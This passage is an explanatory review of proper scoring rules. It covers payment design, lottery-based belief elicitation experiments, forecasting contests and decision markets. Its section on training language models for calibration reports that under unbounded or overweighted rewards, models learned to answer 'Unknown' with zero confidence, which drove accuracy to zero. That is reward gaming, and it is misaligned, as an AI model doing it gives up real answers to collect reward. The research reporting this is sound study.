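| Spherical | 4.08 | 4.0 | −6 |
| Power, k = 1.2 | 3.60 | 3.1 | −22 |
| Logarithmic | 3.39 | 2.8 | no limit |

The quadratic rule is expensive partly because the winner produces four times the precision the buyer needs, compared with twice under the logarithmic rule. But under the logarithmic rule, there is no limit to what a badly wrong forecaster could owe. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore prefer the power rule with k at 1.2, which costs slightly more than the logarithmic rule but limits the forecaster's loss.

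A buyer who never observes the true value can score each forecaster against every other forecaster in turn and average the results, or score each one against the combined estimate of all the others. Both methods cost the same on average, but payments vary much less with the combined estimate.

### What bounded payments cost

The slope of G is the difference between two payments, so if every payment must lie between 0 and 1, the slope must stay between −1 and 1. The total curvature across all beliefs can therefore be at most 2. The quadratic rule spreads this total evenly, so it gives forecasters little reason to be exact near certainty. A forecaster who believes 99.9% but reports 99% loses 0.00008 in expected payment under the quadratic rule and 0.0067 under the logarithmic rule, 83 times as much.

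In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) look for the bounded rule that best rewards a forecaster for doing research at all. Their rule concentrates all of G's curvature at the belief the forecaster would hold without research, so G is V-shaped. If that belief is 50%, the rule pays 1 when the forecaster picks the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise.

Suppose research will move the forecaster's belief to either 25% or 75%. Doing the research then raises the average payment by 0.25 under the V-shaped rule and by 0.0625 under the quadratic rule. Making the quadratic payments four times as large would match the V-shaped rule's incentive, but it would raise their standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.87, twice the V-shaped rule's 0.43. The V-shaped rule is therefore steadier for a given incentive to do research. However, it pays a forecaster who believes 75% the same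 for reporting 60% or 90%. The employer can restore a slight preference for exact reports by mixing in a small amount of the quadratic rule.

The employer needs to know only the average belief before research to set up the V-shaped rule. Li and colleagues show that if she does not know it, the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best she can do, although it can be arbitrarily far from the best rule for when the average is known. Their work grew out of peer grading, where students assess each other's work on several criteria. Averaging a separate score for each criterion can give students very little reason to make an effort. They can have far more reason if each student reads the work and then chooses one criterion to be scored on.

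Risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to do research. In an example from Liu and Saona with the same beliefs, a risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to 0.25 for the research. A mildly risk-averse one would pay up to 0.263, because research also makes the payment less uncertain. With extreme risk aversion, the amount falls towards zero.

A ban on negative payments also makes the outcome-only side payment more expensive. In the rain example, a forecaster who reports 0% and then sees rain scores nothing and has $96 deducted, so the employer must add a flat $96 instead of $90. The honest forecaster's average pay rises from $91 to $97, and the largest possible payment rises from $100 to $160.

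### Scoring rules as training rewards

Researchers also use scoring rules to train language models to state how confident they are. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages guessing, because a confident mistake costs no more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence q. With x equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

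x − (q − x)²

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. It was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other question sets, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still substantial.

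A language model, unlike a weather forecaster, can affect the event it is forecasting. If the reward were the quadratic score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The reward for being right has to prevent this. Because that reward depends only on the outcome, it would not distort a forecast of rain, but here it affects which answer the model gives.

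Suppose a right answer earns a bonus λ on top of the score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster reports p honestly, the average reward is λp + G(p). Answers more likely to be right always earn more only if the slope λ + G′(p) is never negative. The quadratic score, written as a penalty, has G(p) = −p(1 − p). Its slope is never below −1, so a bonus of 1 is enough, and the average reward becomes p², which rises with p.

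Under the logarithmic rule, the slope of G falls without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus works for every question. With a bonus of 1, an answer with less than a 65% chance of being right earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore state their guarantee for bounded rules, with a bonus large enough to cover the bound. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which builds on their method to train models to reason about several possible answers, also limits the guarantee to one class of proper rules.

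Boundedness is enough to make a proper reward safe from deliberate mistakes, but it isn't necessary. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that it is enough for a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. One such reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited, but a wrong answer never earns more than a right one at the same confidence.

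Researchers tested several rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's accuracy on the easier problems in a mathematics set and on the hardest questions in a set with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Mathematics, easier | Missing paragraphs, hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus quadratic score | 51.1% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice the quadratic score | 0.0% | 9.6% |
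| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 53.3% | 20.9% |
| Unbounded reward that meets the condition | 33.1% | 19.2% |

With the unsafe rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. But an unsafe reward does not always cause a collapse. On another mathematics set, adding the full logarithmic score lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. When that score was given a weight of 0.19, accuracy stayed about the same. At that weight, a deliberately wrong answer gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

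The unbounded reward did much worse than rewarding correctness alone on the first mathematics set, even though it creates no incentive to answer wrongly. Its rare but very large penalties may have made training less stable, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

Another remedy is to limit the logarithmic score directly. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains on this score alone and adds a small constant ε to avoid the logarithm of zero. All confidences within ε of 0 earn the same reward, as do all those within ε of 1, so the model has no reason to distinguish between confidences in either range.

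A proper score teaches the model to report the probability that the checker will accept its answer, so errors in checking can also distort the model's confidence. If the checker rejects 10% of right answers at random, a model that is always right learns to report 90%. Damani and colleagues found that checking errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

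Some of the noise arises because reinforcement learning samples one answer and scores only that answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on training models to choose among fixed options, points out that when the right option is known, training can score all the model's probabilities directly. This reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is still necessary when only the result of the chosen action is visible, as when a message goes to one department and nobody learns whether another would have been right.

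## Paying for stated beliefs with a lottery

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) propose paying forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize, to keep risk-averse forecasters from misreporting their beliefs.

The forecaster reports a probability r. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter calculates the squared error (r − x)², where x is again 1 or 0. The experimenter then draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and awards the prize if the error is smaller than the draw. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (r − x)², which is the quadratic score. A forecaster who reports 70% has a 91% chance of winning if the event happens and a 51% chance if it does not.

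A forecaster who believes p and reports r has an overall chance of winning of

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

A person who believes an event is 70% likely wins the lottery 79% of the time if they report 70%, and 75% of the time if they report 50%. Misreporting by 20 percentage points therefore lowers their chance of winning by only four points.

Only two payments are possible, so if u measures how much the forecaster values money, expected utility is

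u(nothing) + chance of winning × [u(prize) − u(nothing)]

The bracket is positive for anyone who wants the prize, so the report with the best chance of winning also has the highest expected utility, whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui extend the proof to people who do not maximise expected utility but always prefer better odds of the same prize. The forecaster still has to combine the uncertainty about the event with the uncertainty of the draw, and she must have nothing else at stake in the event. For example, a farmer whose crop depends on rain may value the prize more in a dry week.

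### The price in noise

Suppose the prize is $1 and the forecaster honestly reports a belief of 70%. The average payment is 79 cents, the same as if the experimenter had paid the quadratic score in dollars. That direct payment would be either 91 or 51 cents, with a variance of 0.034. Under the lottery, the forecaster gets either a dollar or nothing, and the variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.166. The variance is about five times as large because of the random draw.

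The forecaster would need 884 rounds with each report under the lottery, compared with 84 under direct payment, to estimate the four-point advantage over a report of 50% from her winnings alone, with a standard error of two points. The side payment that reduces the variance of an ordinary scoring rule's payments, which depends only on the outcome, doesn't help here because the variance of an all-or-nothing payment depends only on the overall chance of winning.

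But the noise gives her no reason to misreport. Reporting 50% instead of 70% lowers her overall chance of winning and raises the variance of the payment from 0.166 to 0.188. The shaded report does make her chance of winning steadier, since it is 75% whether or not the event happens.

In the first test of the rule, the noisier payment produced more accurate answers. Hossain and Okui told 153 students in Japan how many balls of each colour were in an urn and asked for the chance that a randomly drawn ball would be a given colour. Each student answered once under the lottery rule and once under direct quadratic payment, and an honest answer earned the same on average under both. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 10.3 percentage points under the lottery and 13.0 under direct payment, and the difference in squared errors was significant (p = 0.044). More risk-averse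 students gave answers closer to 50% under direct payment but not under the lottery.

In a second task, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. In theory, even a risk-averse person should answer honestly here under either rule, and Hossain and Okui set the payments so that the payoff from honest answers had the same mean and variance under both. They found no significant difference in accuracy. The lottery therefore had a detectable benefit only in the task where risk aversion should have distorted answers.

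Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, in *Replication* (2020), found that the results of the urn experiment held in a near replication. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also found that paying by lottery made people respond to the quadratic rule as if they were risk-neutral. But in an older experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, lotteries produced less risk-neutral behaviour than money did.

### When participants see the odds

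A scheme is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is the best choice in theory. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), the published version of their 2020 study, adds two tests. Telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the incentives should pick the one that is best in theory. A scheme that passes both tests is *behaviourally incentive compatible*.

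They tested the lottery rule on 299 students in Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each of five treatments. The computer picked a red or a blue urn at random, and the students knew the chance of red, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%. Their first task in each of ten rounds was to report this chance. Because they already knew it, any other answer counted as false. The prize was $8, and every group read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it.

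The information group also saw the chance of winning under each urn for any answer they considered. After each round, they saw the chance of winning that their answers had earned. A second group had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third saw no numbers about the incentives. A fourth began without numbers but saw the chances they had earned after each round, and a fifth read a description of the payment rule without calculated figures.

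| Treatment | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% | Of all reports on those chances: moved towards 50% | Moved towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Information and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
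| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Information about the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of the students without this information were truthful in all ten rounds, more than three times the share among those with it. The false reports in the information group were off by 17 percentage points on average, so most were not accidental movements of the slider. Some students said they left their answer at 50% because that guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

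The same thing happened when the students had to work out a probability themselves. After seeing balls from the chosen urn, they reported an updated chance of red. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of the information group's answers were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without information.

For the second test, Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting task. They asked 162 people to choose from eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, each with its own chance of winning, and participants knew how likely the red ticket was to count. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, the best pair won 84% of the time overall. But 51% of participants chose a pair with more equal chances of winning than the best pair, and another 20% chose one with less equal chances, so at most 30% chose the best pair.

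False reports can also change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which students added numbers and then stated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When students had no information about the incentives, women put their chance 15 percentage points lower than men who performed equally well. When they had it, the gap was four points and not statistically significant, mainly because the men's answers had moved towards the centre. A researcher using the second set of answers would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

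Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data, without adding new participants, and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to repeat the experiment with 140 people at a conference, using the known odds of the UK National Lottery, but had a sample of eight.

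### Paid answers against unpaid ones online

Students in a laboratory listen to instructions read aloud, but online participants may be hurrying to the next job. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) recruited 470 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They compared the lottery rule with a flat bonus of 20 cents per answer and with a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, another scheme that makes honesty the best choice in theory.

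In the standard form of that mechanism, the experimenter draws a random percentage after the forecaster reports. If the draw is higher than the report, the forecaster gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. Otherwise she wins if the event happens. If she reports honestly, she always gets the gamble she thinks is better.

The flat bonus never varied, while the bonuses under the other two schemes had standard deviations of about 20 cents per answer. Yet on questions with known answers, such as the chance of a die roll, the three groups were equally accurate on average. Participants with less education did better under the two complex schemes. Both schemes took longer to explain than the flat bonus, and participants found them harder.

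Burdea and Woon also asked people how sure they were of their answers to a factual quiz and how well they thought others had done. On these questions, the flat bonus produced the most answers of exactly 50%, and the lottery rule produced the fewest. An answer of 50% can have more than one cause, which may explain why this looks like the reverse of what happened in Pittsburgh. A student who has just read that the chance is 80% and answers 50% may be hedging. Someone paid a flat bonus may answer 50% to avoid thinking about a hard question, and a payment for accuracy gives that person a reason to try.

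The lottery rule did worse in a later online comparison, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026). It led to systematically larger errors than asking people for their beliefs with no incentive for accuracy. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, but by less. People who were better at reasoning about probability made fewer errors under that mechanism, but not under the lottery rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, people who found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen under the lottery rule.

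### Noise, flat incentives or complexity

All five Pittsburgh treatments used the same prize and lottery, so payments for a given answer were equally noisy in every group. The treatments differed in how much the students knew about the odds. In the choice among ticket pairs, participants went wrong after seeing only the odds, with no earlier draws to mislead them. These comparisons therefore don't support the conclusion that noise made a correct incentive fail.

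Danz and colleagues also ran their information test on the ordinary quadratic rule, which has no lottery. With information, 39.2% of reports were false, compared with 25.6% without it, and misreporting was again worst for chances other than 50%. Risk aversion could explain shading under this rule, but the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The failure evidently does not require the lottery's extra noise.

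Noise is most likely to have had an effect in the feedback group, because these students learned about the incentives from one outcome at a time. Between the first two rounds and the last two, the share of their reports that moved towards the nearer extreme rose by 12 percentage points, while the share that moved towards 50% rose by only six. Danz and colleagues, though, treat the overall rise in false reports as further evidence of a pull towards the centre. A student who is told 80% and answers 90% sees a 99% chance of winning instead of 96% in four rounds out of five, and a 19% chance instead of 36% in the other. A few rounds of feedback can therefore make exaggeration look profitable. This explanation is speculative, since it rests on 60 students and two rounds at each end. It also concerns only the noise in the event itself, because the screen showed the chance of winning, which leaves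 out the noise of the lottery draw.

Flat incentives are a more plausible cause. A false report that is off by 17 points lowers the chance of winning an $8 prize by less than three points, which is worth about 22 cents. The experimenters paid for only one of the three guesses in two of the ten rounds, so the expected cost of one such report was about a cent and a half. The incentives were equally flat for students who couldn't see them, so flatness can explain the difference between the groups only if seeing how little a false report cost made students careless or more willing to hedge.

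Flatness also doesn't explain the direction of the errors. Under the quadratic rule, a report that is 10 points too high lowers the expected payoff by the same amount as one that is 10 points too low. Students who had stopped caring should have erred equally often in both directions, but the information group moved towards 50% much more often than away from it.

The calculator comes closest to isolating complexity, because it left the odds on the screen and combined them for participants. It cut the share of reports that moved towards 50% from 28.3% to 16.9% (p = 0.034). Danz and colleagues estimate, from the rates for chances other than 50%, that the inability to combine the two chances accounts for about a quarter of false reports. They attribute 38% to the task itself, such as confusion about the question, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. That remainder could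 include a wish to hedge, which a calculator would not remove, or indifference to a very small loss. The calculator reduces complexity, but it also exposes flatness by making the loss easier to see.

A complicated payment rule need not lead to more false reports if participants never see its consequences. The description-only group read that the computer would draw two random numbers. They would win if the event happened and their report was above the smaller number, or if it did not happen and their report was below the larger one. This gives the same odds as the squared-error rule. The group made false reports 24.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in the group without information. Only one of the 60 students in the group without information asked to see the payment rule afterwards. Students in that group were more accurate, but they were following the experimenters'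 assurance that honesty was best, and the size of the incentive can hardly have influenced them.

Banko-Ferran and colleagues also found larger errors online under the lottery rule than under the standard Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which suggests that noise and flatness aren't the whole explanation. For a given prize, a misreport lowers the expected payment only half as much under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism as under the lottery rule. With a belief of 70%, an honest report wins 74.5% of the time and a report of 50% wins 72.5%. The honest payment has a variance of 0.19 on a $1 prize, slightly more than the lottery rule's 0.166. If noise and flatness alone determined the errors, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism should have produced the larger ones, unless the prizes differed enough to reverse the comparison.

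To separate the causes, an experiment would have to vary the prize size, the draw and the display of the odds independently. The draw would be the easiest to isolate. The experimenter could pay some participants their quadratic score in money, give others the same score as a chance of winning the prize, and show both groups the same numbers on the screen. Hossain and Okui came close to this design, and the draw improved accuracy in their experiment.

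Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with stronger incentives when a study does not need an exact probability. Suppose a student knows that the red urn has an 80% chance of being the correct one, and the experimenter pays the prize for naming the correct urn. Naming blue instead of red lowers the student's chance of winning by 60 percentage points, from 80% to 20%. Under the lottery rule, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers it by one point. The payment for an honest answer is slightly noisier with the simpler question, with a variance of 0.16 on a $1 prize, compared with 0.134 under the lottery rule. The original gender study paid students $1 for guessing their rank correctly, and found the same gap in confidence as the replication without information.

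## Forecasting contests: the highest score or a fair lottery

Most forecasting contests give one or a few large prizes to the entrants with the highest total scores. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters". A single large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and costs less to administer. But it can also reward dishonest forecasts, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to get a high score on average, not necessarily the best way to finish first.

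*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two entrants and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first honestly reports 80%, she scores higher only when the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so she gives herself an 80% chance.

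Even a perfect forecaster can lose to people who exaggerate. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

The temptation to misreport fades slowly as events are added. Suppose 100 people predict 100 tosses of a fair coin under the quadratic rule. If everyone reports 50%, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one person instead reports a 60% chance of heads every time, they score 0.01 points less per toss on average, but they beat all the others if at least 56 tosses come up heads, which has a 14% chance. Misreporting this way would improve their chance of winning until the contest had a little over 500 tosses.

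Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. In *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere (2020) describes the same conflict on platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, where trying to finish in the top few differs from trying to be accurate.

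### One lottery per event

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A set of yes/no events can turn out in only finitely many ways, but an entrant can choose among infinitely many reports. So some different reports must win in exactly the same cases, and an entrant who believes one of them would have the same chance of winning by submitting another.

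Their solution is to add chance. After each event, the organiser draws one entrant to receive a point, and whoever has the most points at the end wins the prize. With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1, an entrant's chance of the point is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. An entrant's own score is highest on average when she reports honestly. Subtracting the others' scores doesn't change this, even if they know more than she does, because her report can't affect their scores. As under the lottery rule for individual forecasters, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

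Dividing each score by the total would also give chances that add up to 1, but entrants could then gain by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an entrant believes an event has a 50% chance and her only rival reports 100%. With division, reporting 50% gives her a 71% chance of winning, while reporting 80% gives her 74%. The rival scores zero if the event doesn't happen, so she wins in that case with either report, and the higher report improves her chances if the event does happen.

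With several events, the proof also requires *belief independence*, which means that learning about one event wouldn't change an entrant's beliefs about the others or about rivals' reports on them. Each report then affects only her chance of that event's point, and an extra point can only help her.

The 2018 version by Witkowski and colleagues shows how correlated events can reward exaggeration. Two entrants believe there is an 80% chance that all of a long series of events will happen and a 20% chance that none will. If one reports 80% for each event and the other reports 100%, the exaggerator has a 52% chance of winning each point when the events happen. Over a few thousand events, that advantage almost guarantees her the prize. Exaggerating therefore raises her overall chance of winning from 50% to nearly 80%. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) addresses this case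 with a weaker standard that only requires reports to stay close to beliefs.

The organiser can avoid the independence assumption by picking one event at random and awarding the whole prize by that event's lottery. Forecasters then do best by reporting honestly, however the events are related, but the better forecaster's chance of winning no longer approaches certainty as the number of events grows.

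### How many events the lottery needs

Suppose two entrants have average scores of 0.9 and 0.7, which give the better entrant a 60% chance of winning each point and the other a 40% chance. It takes about 65 events for the better entrant to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If a single event decides the prize, the better entrant's chance of winning stays at 60% however many events there are.

Suppose instead that the organiser adds up the scores, and that every event has a 90% chance of happening. An entrant who always reports 80% scores 0.90 on average, and one who always reports 44% scores 0.70. The first entrant has the higher total with 98% probability after six events, and the probability stays above 95% from then on. The first entrant's average lead is 0.2 per event under both methods, but the variance of that lead is 0.96 per event when the organiser counts lottery points and only 0.047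 when she adds up scores. The lottery leads entrants to report honestly, but it makes the reward about 20 times noisier, measured by variance.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that their lottery picks the most accurate of n entrants with probability at least π if the number of independent events is at least

2(n − 1)²/Δ² × ln(2(n − 1)/(1 − π))

where Δ is the gap in average score between the best entrant and the next. This is a guarantee that covers the worst case, so fewer events may be enough. In the two-person example it gives 184, almost three times the 65 that the contest actually needs. With 100 entrants and a gap of 0.1, it gives about 16 million. These results are theoretical, and the 2018 version left experimental comparisons with other contest rules for later work.

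They also prove that, for two entrants and one event, no other truthful contest gives the better forecaster a higher chance of winning. The proof covers contests that treat entrants alike, respond smoothly to reports and always favour the more accurate entrant. The noise is therefore hard to avoid if the organiser insists on exact honesty.

Frongillo and colleagues found that the lottery needs far fewer events than the original proof suggested. For a winner whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with probability of error δ, their limit is

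5(n − 1)/ε² × ln(4(n − 1)/δ)

With n = 100 entrants, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 444,000 events. The improvement comes from the small variance of each entrant's points, since no entrant has more than a 2/n chance of winning a given point.

That same cap means the lottery needs many events when the contest is large. Suppose one of 100 entrants is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. The perfect entrant has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has just under a 1% chance. After 100 events she has two points on average, while the luckiest of the others usually has at least four. Frongillo and colleagues prove that with n entrants, the number of events this lottery needs grows at least in proportion to n ln n. The same is true of similar truthful contests that award one point per event.

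### Settling for nearly honest reports

Frongillo and colleagues get around this limit by giving up exact honesty. The organiser adds up each entrant's quadratic scores and then draws the winner, with chances in proportion to

e^(η × total score)

The organiser chooses a small positive number, η. An entrant who leads another by L points is e^(ηL) times as likely to win. With a large η, the highest scorer would nearly always win, which would restore the incentive to exaggerate. With a small η, a single event changes each entrant's chance of winning only slightly, and almost linearly with the entrant's score on that event. The entrant then has nearly the same incentive as someone whose reward is the score itself.

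They prove that any report more than 4η away from an entrant's belief is worse for her than some closer report, whatever her rivals do. This still assumes that entrants regard the events as independent. With η at ε/40, the limit on exaggeration is ε/10, which is one percentage point when ε is 0.1. The number of events that guarantees a good winner is then

200/ε² × ln(2n/δ)

This grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. The table compares the guarantees for a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error.

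| Entrants | Highest score, if everyone is honest | Event lottery | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 29,600 | 119,800 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 165,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5.6 million | 211,900 |

Frongillo and colleagues also prove that, even with honest entrants, the number of events needed must grow at least logarithmically with the number of entrants. They conclude that strategic behaviour does not increase the number of events needed, but this ignores constant factors, and here the constant is about 100. The Kaggle basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events. That is enough for the highest-score guarantee with honest entrants, which needs about 1,800 events, but exponential weighting would need 196,000 and the event lottery 2.3 million.

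Exponential weighting is also of little use in small contests. With fewer than about 38 entrants, its guarantee requires more events than the lottery's. In the two-person example, setting η at 0.005 limits exaggeration to two percentage points, but the better entrant then needs about 2,900 events to have a 95% chance of winning, compared with 65 under the exactly truthful lottery.

A sponsor who tolerates more exaggeration can choose a larger η. Suppose one of 100 entrants scores 0.2 more per event on average than each of the others. With η at 0.025, which allows reports to be up to ten percentage points off, she has a 95% chance of winning after about 1,500 events, if the exaggeration doesn't change her lead much. Under the event lottery, she would need roughly 50,000 events to have the same chance.

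### When exaggeration is worth accepting

A sponsor may want the forecasts themselves, or may only want to find a good forecaster to hire. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a highest-score contest can fail at the first aim however many events it has. In its example, one entrant knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and report 50%. With at least 32 events, the informed entrant improves her chance of winning by reporting 30% and 70% instead.

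She loses if more than 30% of the events go against her when she is honest, or more than 40% when she hedges. With 32 events, hedging lowers her chance of losing from about 800 in a million to about 5 in a million. She would hardly notice this advantage, but if she hedges to get it, the sponsor receives forecasts that are off by 20 percentage points on every event.

Trailing entrants have the opposite incentive, since they can win only with a lucky run. Monroe and colleagues find that two rivals will report almost honestly if each thinks the other is about as good and is unsure what the other will report. Honest reporting is less likely with more good entrants, because each has to beat the best score among all the others. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less on public leaderboards, so that entrants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

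Yet the best forecaster still wins with high probability in their example. They conjecture that a highest-score contest can generally pick the best entrant with a number of events that grows only logarithmically, even when reports are far from honest. If so, a sponsor who only wants to hire someone should usually accept the exaggeration when there are hundreds of entrants, because the noise in the event lottery would obscure the differences between them. Entrants would still spend time studying their rivals that they could have spent on better forecasts.

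A sponsor who plans to act on the forecasts has more reason to use the event lottery, especially with few entrants and largely unrelated events. The lottery gives forecasters a reason to be honest even if there are too few events to identify the best one. But that reason is weak in a large contest. With 100 entrants, a report that is ten percentage points off lowers the chance of a point by only 0.01 percentage points, so the incentive is even weaker than under the lottery rule for individual forecasters.

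Exaggeration doesn't always make the combined forecast worse. In a model by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite this model and reply that more advanced ways of combining forecasts do better than simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either the event lottery or exponential weighting. They attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of choosing winners at random, and propose reducing the noise instead. If an event with a 5% chance happens, the usual contest heavily penalises an entrant who reported 6%. Their method compares her report with a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, which might be 4%. The combination gives more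 weight to entrants whose forecasts on the other questions matched what happened.

Scoring entrants against a combined forecast replaces an unbiased but noisy standard with a steadier one that may be biased. If most entrants share a mistake, the method can penalise the one who avoids it. But on real forecasting data, its scores predicted entrants' results on new questions better than the usual scores did. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the organiser scores reports against the true probabilities, honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that no entrant gains by exaggerating while the others are honest. They don't prove this for the combined forecast used in place of those probabilities.

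## Decision markets that sometimes pick an action at random

When a firm asks experts which of two investments is more likely to make a profit, and then acts on their answers, the experts have some control over which forecast the firm can check. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a *decision market* for choices like this. Experts take turns revising a starting forecast of the result of each possible action. The firm then takes the action with the best predicted result and pays each expert for how much their revision improved that forecast's score. Nobody learns what the other actions would have led to, so the firm cancels all payments for those forecasts.

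Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that choosing the action with the best forecast can reward false forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a firm that must choose between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 33%. If she reports this, the firm chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she improved only the solar forecast. If she reports 33% for solar and 0% for wind, the firm chooses solar, and she can expect to earn $11 for correcting the solar forecast if the firm pays $100 times the quadratic score. She loses no money for her false wind forecast, and the firm makes the investment she thinks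 is worse.

The same thing can happen when an expert's information should not change the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example in which a market puts developer A's chance of finishing a project on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. B is the better hire either way, but the expert can profit from knowing more about A only by persuading the manager not to hire B.

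A different scoring rule would not help. Suppose the firm is certain not to take some action, and two experts disagree only about that action. Both expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, and it can't match both of their beliefs.

### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

Chen and colleagues' solution is to take every action a with some positive probability φₐ and to divide the score for that action by φₐ. If sₐ is the expected score for the forecast about action a, the expert's average payment with two actions is

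φ₁ × (s₁/φ₁) + φ₂ × (s₂/φ₂) = s₁ + s₂

The probabilities cancel, so the expert earns the same on average as if the firm had taken both actions and scored both forecasts. She therefore gains nothing by steering the firm towards either action.

Suppose the energy firm chooses the investment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the expert is honest, she has a 10% chance of being paid an average of $111 for her solar forecast, so that forecast is again worth $11. If she reports 0% for wind, she still earns an average of $11 for solar, but she loses an average of $16 for wind because the firm might now test that forecast.

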